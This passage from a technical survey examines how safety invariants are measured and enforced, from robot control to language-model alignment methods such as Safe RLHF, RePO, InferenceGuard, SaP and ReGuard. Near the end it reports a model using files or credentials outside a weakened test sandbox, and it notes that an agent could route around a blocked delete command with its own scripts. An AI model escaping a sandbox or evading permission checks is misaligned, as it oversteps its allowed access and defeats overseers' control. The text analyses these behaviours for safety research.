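A safety filter can itself cause such a shift. Tabbara and colleagues collected their samples with the uncorrected filters. Subtracting the correction made each filter intervene earlier, which took the car to states that were rare in its backup policy's training. Larger corrections didn't reliably reduce violations. The filter with the largest correction, 2.37, had violations in 22% of trials, and the one with the smallest, 0.87, had them in 2%. The researchers blame early intervention for much of this. However, the correction also measures how wrong each network was, so the worst filter may have had more violations because its network was the worst. Their remedy works in either case. They run the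 final combination of controller and filter from new starting states and calculate the guarantee from those runs.

### How an average hides violations

In benchmarks such as DSRL and those modelled on Safety-Gymnasium, a policy often counts as safe if its mean cost is below a limit. In November 2026, Wang and Zhang's viability method met this standard on all 17 of its DSRL tasks, with a limit of 10 per run, but its mean cost was above zero on 12 of them.

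Little can be inferred about single runs from those averages. On CarCircle, the mean cost over 60 runs was 1.1. If each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, that is 66 unsafe steps in total, which could come from one bad run or from one brief violation in almost every run. On the other five tasks, the published cost is 0.00, but this is a rounded fraction of the limit, so two unsafe steps in 60 runs would also appear as 0.00. Even if all 60 runs were free of violations, the failure rate could still be about 5%.

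The limit also affects which method ranks first, because the comparison ranks all policies below the limit by reward alone. On DroneRun, a method called CDT comes first among the policies counted as safe, with a reward of 0.71 and about 6 unsafe steps per run. Wang and Zhang's own policy earned a reward of 0.57 with a published cost of 0.00.

Ending a run early can also hide danger. GS and colleagues point out that a policy can avoid all violations by ending every run immediately. They count a run as failed if the policy misses its goal or exceeds its cost budget, so a policy can't pass by doing nothing. To test an invariant this way, the engineer has to set the budget to zero.

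### What to report instead

A reader who wants to know whether a policy keeps an invariant needs at least the following:

- **The share of runs with any violation**, with the number of runs and an upper limit, for each trained policy separately. Reports of *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*'s kind, which give the share of safe runs instead of a mean cost, are much easier to interpret.
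- **The worst violation**, as the smallest safety margin in any run. A drone that exceeds its ceiling by 4 millimetres has a different problem from one that exceeds it by half a metre.
- **The starting states**, including any that the researchers excluded. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* drew its driving tests from the same pool of scenarios as its training, so they don't show how the policy handles new roads.
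- **Interventions**, as the share of steps in which a filter or backup policy took over. Without this figure, nobody can tell whether the policy learned to be safe or the filter did the work.
- **Results under adversarial disturbance**, with the strength of the disturbance and how the researchers searched for it.

Random tests often miss rare combinations of events. On the icy road, the car at d = 5 and v = 1 crashes only if its brakes slip six times in a row. It takes about 3 million random runs to have a 95% chance of seeing this crash, while an adversary that controls the slips can cause it in one. Adversarial runs don't give a failure rate, because the adversary's choices don't follow the real distribution of disturbances. If a learned adversary like the one Rao and colleagues used finds no failures, the reason may be a poor search rather than a safe policy.

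### From the simulator to the real system

Millions of failure-free runs in a simulator put an upper bound on a policy's failure rate only in that simulator. Suppose a simulated car brakes at 5 m/s² and needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s. A policy that always starts braking 42 metres from a wall passes every test. If the real car's worn brakes manage only 4 m/s², it needs 50 metres and hits the wall at 8 m/s every time. No number of runs with the simulator's 5 m/s² brakes would have revealed this failure.

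GS and colleagues test for such differences by adding noise to the policy's observations and actions at a grid of levels and recording where the policy still passes. This shows how much of that noise the policy tolerates, but the engineer has to choose noise that resembles the real errors. For example, braking noise redrawn at every step largely averages out over a stop, whereas worn brakes are weaker at every step.

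Another approach is to measure the error. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) learns a model of the dynamics from data and uses conformal prediction to account for the model's mistakes. It then checks whether the system is likely to stay safe over a fixed horizon. If an engineer can show that no event's probability differs by more than 1 percentage point between simulator and reality, the real failure rate is at most the upper bound estimated from simulation plus 1 percentage point. After a few hundred simulated runs without a failure, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from that added point, so further simulation hardly helps.

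Feng and colleagues' racing car completed 10 real laps without a collision, a recent example of successful transfer. Even if the laps were independent, that result would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 26% per lap. They probably weren't independent, since the same car drove them under the same motion-capture cameras. The certified backup policy for RoboRacer didn't transfer reliably even from its verified model to a simulator, where it collided in four of five runs.

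Tests on hardware are also noisy. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) found that the same trained policy scored differently when tested twice on a real robot arm. Between two blocks of ten trials, chance could explain any difference smaller than about six successes. If a real run takes three minutes, showing a failure rate below 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure, or 15 hours. Showing a rate below one in a million would take a single robot about 17 years of continuous runs without a failure.

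## Invariants for language models

A language model is also a learned policy. Given a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a program draws one token and adds it to the text. Developers want some harmful outputs never to occur, and this requirement is an invariant. Predicting the effect of an action is easier than for a robot, because adding a token changes the text in a known way, but deciding which texts are failures is hard.

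### Text as a system with known dynamics

The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, write the dynamics as

sₜ₊₁ = sₜ ⊕ yₜ,

where yₜ is the new token and ⊕ means adding it to the end. The model may choose its token at random, but once it has chosen, there is only one possible next state. No grid could hold these states: with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens.

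If the rule concerns only the text, stopping writing is a simple backup policy, like standing still for the car. Every text that isn't yet a failure is then in the viability kernel, provided that stopping there is acceptable. It may not be acceptable if, for example, instructions for taking a medicine would end just before the maximum dose.

The car's safety margin is a distance that a sensor can measure, but nobody has a formula for a text's safety margin that is negative for exactly the harmful texts. Researchers therefore train a network on human judgements and use its score instead.

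Tool calls make the dynamics unknown again. A language model acting as an agent can send an email, buy something or run a program, and the result depends on a world that its text describes only in part. Stopping may also no longer be safe. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) gives the example of a model steering a car towards an obstacle at high speed, where refusing to act can cause a crash.

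### Safe RLHF and the average over prompts

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's preferences between responses. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, added a limit on harm:

1. Crowdworkers label each response as safe or harmful, using 14 categories of harm. They also rank pairs of responses, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
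2. A reward model learns to predict the helpfulness rankings. A cost model learns the harm labels and rankings, and gives harmful responses a positive score and harmless ones a negative score.
3. Lagrangian training increases the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit.

Dai and colleagues first write their goal as an invariant that requires every response to every prompt to have a cost of at most zero. They then replace it with a limit on the average cost, because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the safety of every possible response.

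Suppose a model answers three prompts. Its answer about a recipe has a cost of −9, its answer about a tax form has a cost of −3, and its answer to a request for a poison has a cost of +6. The average is −2, so the model meets an average cost limit of zero even though it explained how to make the poison. If further training lowers the cost of the recipe answer to −12, the cost of the poison answer can rise to +9 without changing the average.

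For robots, limiting the expected cost to zero was equivalent to an invariant because no cost was negative. Here, safe answers have negative costs, so they can offset harmful answers in the average.

The method still reduced harm considerably. Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, in three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, they added prompts that had got past the model's safety training. On their evaluation prompts, crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of responses harmful before the training and 2.45% after it. These human judgements are closer to real harm than a cost score is, but the method's limit applies only to the score.

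A cost model trained on data from all three rounds agreed with the human safety labels on 85.83% of test responses. The labels are uncertain too, since crowdworkers agreed with each other on safety only 66.53% of the time. If a cost model misjudges 14% of harmful responses and 14% of harmless ones, and half of a policy's responses are harmful, then 14% of the responses the cost model accepts are harmful. A policy could therefore keep its cost score below zero in every run and still do harm in about one run out of seven. Training can make this worse, because it favours any rewarding response that the cost model wrongly accepts.

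*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves convergence for a version of Safe RLHF that covers conversations of any length. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy run during training, including variants run only to collect feedback, to meet the harm limits with high probability. But these limits apply to a policy as a whole, so a policy that meets them can still give a harmful answer.

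A language model can meet an average cost limit without retraining. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) draws several responses from an existing model and picks the one with the highest reward minus λ times its cost. It calculates the λ at which the average cost just meets the limit.

### A limit for every prompt

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the offsetting "safety compensation". Its method, RePO, replaces each cost C with max(C, 0). The costs of the three answers become 0, 0 and 6, so their average stays above zero until the answer about the poison is safe.

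During training, a response with a cost of at most zero is scored only on helpfulness, and any other response is also penalized. The penalty's weight can only rise, like the multiplier under a cost limit of zero, so Peng and colleagues cap it. They compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO, which trains for safety and helpfulness one after the other. All three methods started from Alpaca-7B.

| Model | Average cost | Safe by the cost model | Safe by GPT-4 |
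|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |

Safe RLHF's average cost is far below zero, yet the same cost model classifies more than 9% of its responses as harmful. RePO reduces that share to about 4% and was the only one of the three methods that made Alpaca-7B more helpful according to the reward model.

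The 96% comes from the cost model that RePO trained against. GPT-4 judged 28% of RePO's responses unsafe. The two tests used different prompt sets, which may explain some of the gap. By either measure, RePO reduces violations but does not produce an invariant.

*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) gives each training example its own multiplier, much as RCRL does for each state. The model's probability of refusing must be at least a set minimum for every harmful prompt and below a set maximum for every harmless one, so the model can't satisfy the rule by refusing everything. A quadratic penalty on violations stabilises training.

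On test prompts, the average violation among the worst 5% was 0.09, compared with 0.31 under an average limit. In a separate experiment on ranking search results, tightening the average limit hardly changed the worst cases, because the model improved mainly on examples that were already easy. The safety model trained with one multiplier per example refused every harmful prompt in a held-out set and lost about 5% of its win rate on ordinary instructions, while averaging methods lost 9% at the same refusal rate.

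On another set of prompts, a learned cost model rated 96% of the responses harmless. The constraint applies only to the probability of a refusal, not to harm or to that score. If the minimum probability were 0.99, a model could satisfy every constraint and still answer one harmful request in a hundred. Hounie and colleagues also don't bound how well the result generalizes from the training prompts to new ones.

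### Keeping a model safe while it learns something else

Fine-tuning a safe model on new data can undo its safety training. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) prevents this by applying a control barrier function to the training process. The state is the network's weights, and each training update is an action. If an update would move the weights out of the safe set, or too fast towards its edge, the method replaces it with the closest update that does neither.

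The safe set is defined on a fixed collection of prompts with good responses. At most 5% of these responses may become more than about 10% less likely than before fine-tuning. That condition changes abruptly when a response crosses the threshold, so the method uses a smoother and stricter one. In the experiments, the stricter condition limits the average of max(Δ, 0) to 0.005, where Δ is the drop in the log-probability of a response. As in RePO, taking max(Δ, 0) stops responses that became more likely from offsetting those that became less likely.

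Entesari and Fazlyab fine-tuned three models on tasks in which half the training examples were harmful. They then tested the models on 700 harmful prompts and used a moderation classifier to label the responses. The table shows the share of responses the classifier labelled harmful when the fine-tuning task was to classify the sentiment of film reviews.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the constraint |
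|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 35.0% | 54.6% | 34.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 54.6% | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6% | 91.0% | 77.6% |

As designed, the constraint kept the models about as safe as they had been. For Llama, that meant harmful responses to more than three quarters of the prompts. Its rate had been only 55.3% before the researchers' own safety training, so the method preserved a starting point that was already less safe than the original model.

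The proof that the weights stay in the safe set also assumes exact gradients. In practice, each update estimates them from a small batch of examples, and the noise can push the weights out of the set. Even with exact gradients, the invariant would apply to the probabilities the model assigns to 5,000 stored responses and would not directly constrain what it writes to a user.

### A budget that runs down as the model writes

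Ji and colleagues adapt the budget in Sauté RL to text. Their method, InferenceGuard, leaves the language model's weights alone and keeps track of the remaining budget z as the model writes:

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ) / γ, with z₀ = d.

Here cₜ is the harm cost of the latest token and d is the total budget. Dividing by γ accounts for discounting. If z falls to zero or below, the response counts as infinitely bad. The costs must never be negative, because otherwise harmless sentences could refill the budget and offset harmful ones within a single response.

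InferenceGuard writes a response in blocks of tokens. For each block, it samples several continuations from the language model, and a second network predicts whether the finished response will stay within the budget and how helpful it will be. This network takes the language model's internal state as input instead of the text, which keeps it small and fast. InferenceGuard then extends the best continuations.

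Ji and colleagues prove that an optimal policy with a finite expected cost stays within the budget almost surely, as in Sauté RL with an infinite penalty. A safe policy exists if every prompt has at least one response within the budget, and a short refusal would often qualify. But the theorem describes an exact optimum. InferenceGuard searches a limited number of samples with a learned predictor, so it may find no safe continuation even when one exists.

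With Alpaca-7B, 91.04% of responses stayed within the budget, whereas the theorem's ideal policy would stay within it almost surely. With Beaver-7B-v3, already trained with Safe RLHF, all responses did. Versions of other search methods that penalized cost often had a reasonable average cost but exceeded the budget on some prompts. Both the theorem and the percentages are based on scores from Safe RLHF's cost model, so a harmful response with a low score counts as safe. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safety training, to future work.

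Other methods check an expected score at each token without tracking a budget. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) shows that requiring the finished text's expected safety score to stay above a limit at every step is stricter than requiring it once for the whole response. The per-step requirement is still a limit on an average.

### Limits on internal representations

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers before it picks a token. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) defines a safe set in the space of these lists. Its method, SaP, uses texts labelled safe or unsafe to learn flat boundaries that together enclose the safe set. While the model writes, SaP checks whether the current list lies inside the set. If it doesn't, SaP moves it to approximately the nearest point inside, and the model uses that point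 to pick its next token. This resembles the projection layer in PS2-RL, except that SaP corrects the network's internal state instead of its action.

For each of three language models, the researchers trained SaP on examples of the three most effective jailbreak methods, then tested it against nine methods. It cut the average success rate of the attacks more than most other defences did, and the models kept their accuracy on a general knowledge test.

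A program that solved the projection exactly could keep the internal state inside the region at every token, which would be a true invariant. But staying inside the region would not guarantee harmless output, because the boundaries classified only 91.24%, 90.82% and 83.96% of test examples correctly on the three models. An ordinary neural network of the same size did better on all three, with 97.28% on the first, which suggests that the true boundary is not made of a few flat pieces. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) found some evidence against this. Its method started from different features of the internal state and ended with just two flat boundaries.

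PS2-RL can prove that its safe set contains no failures because it has a formula for the drone's height. SaP learns its safe region only from labelled examples, so its guarantee can be no better than its classifier. A new kind of attack may produce harmful text from inside that region.

### Guardrails that predict consequences

Pandya and colleagues define failure by what happens in the world rather than by what the text contains. Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model with 1 billion parameters that reads a description of the situation and estimates a reachability value using Fisac's discounted recursion. If a proposed action's value is too low, ReGuard substitutes its own action, so it works as a safety filter for any other language model.

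In the first test, a language model steered a simulated car past obstacles, using only a written description of the car's surroundings. The safety margin was the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and a run failed if the car collided or left the road. When ReGuard chose the actions, 18.8% of runs failed. A version that could read the car's exact position failed in 13.2%. A policy of the same kind, trained on another language model's judgments of whether each action was safe, failed in 55.6%, so learning from simulated outcomes greatly reduced failures.

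ReGuard detected only 56% of the actions from which its own recovery would fail, and accepted the rest. Fisac's discounting encourages this kind of error.

The researchers also tested a monitor that predicts only whether the next step will be a failure. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it raised an alarm, and it did not increase the number of runs that reached the goal. Adding a recovery policy hardly improved the success rate, because the alarm often came when a crash was already unavoidable. The supervisor in the example of the car and the wall failed for the same reason.

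In another test, the model only gave advice to a simulated driver. ReGuard's warnings reduced failures from 54.7% to 25.4% of runs. For a driver who listened only to urgent warnings, failures fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. The researchers supplied the correct manoeuvre, so this test measured whether ReGuard could persuade the driver, not whether it could choose the manoeuvre itself.

The third test was online shopping. The agent could remove up to five items from a cart and had to bring the total below $50 before checkout. ReGuard succeeded with 7 of 8 carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. The model ReGuard was built on succeeded with 5. With one failure in eight, the true failure rate could be as high as 47%.

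These results concern simulated outcomes, which are closer to real harm than a cost model's score for a text, but they depend on a reliable simulator. It is easier to simulate a road or a shopping cart than an email's effects on its reader. Pandya and colleagues list this as a limitation, as well as each guardrail learning only a single fixed rule.

### Exact rules on actions

Some rules can be enforced without a learned model. If an agent may spend at most $50, a short program outside the language model can add up its purchases and reject any that would exceed the limit. Each purchase has an exact price, so this enforces the limit in every run, as long as every purchase goes through the program. Such a permission check could have kept spending within budget for all eight carts by refusing to pay for those that were too expensive. However, it wouldn't have chosen which items to remove, so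 some users would have received none of their shopping.

Permission checks can enforce rules about actions, such as "delete files only in this folder" or "send email only to these addresses". They can't enforce rules about consequences, such as "don't delete the only copy of someone's thesis" or "don't email a secret", because checking those rules requires a prediction that may be wrong.

An exact rule can also miss another route to the same effect. If a check blocks the delete command but lets the agent run its own scripts, the agent can still delete the file with a script, or overwrite it. The engineer has to show that every route passes through the check. This is a claim about the computer system, not the language model, so engineers can establish it with ordinary security methods even if nobody can predict the model's behaviour.

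Developers still report how often the models themselves break a rule. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers tests of a model that Anthropic released in November 2026. A sandbox is a closed environment meant to confine a program. In a sandbox the testers had deliberately weakened, Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

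That is a large improvement, but if an agent had an independent 3.1% chance of breaking out in each task, it would have a 96% chance of doing so at least once in 100 tasks. Because the sandbox was weakened, this rate measures how often the model uses a gap when there is one, and doesn't predict how often it would escape from a sandbox without gaps.
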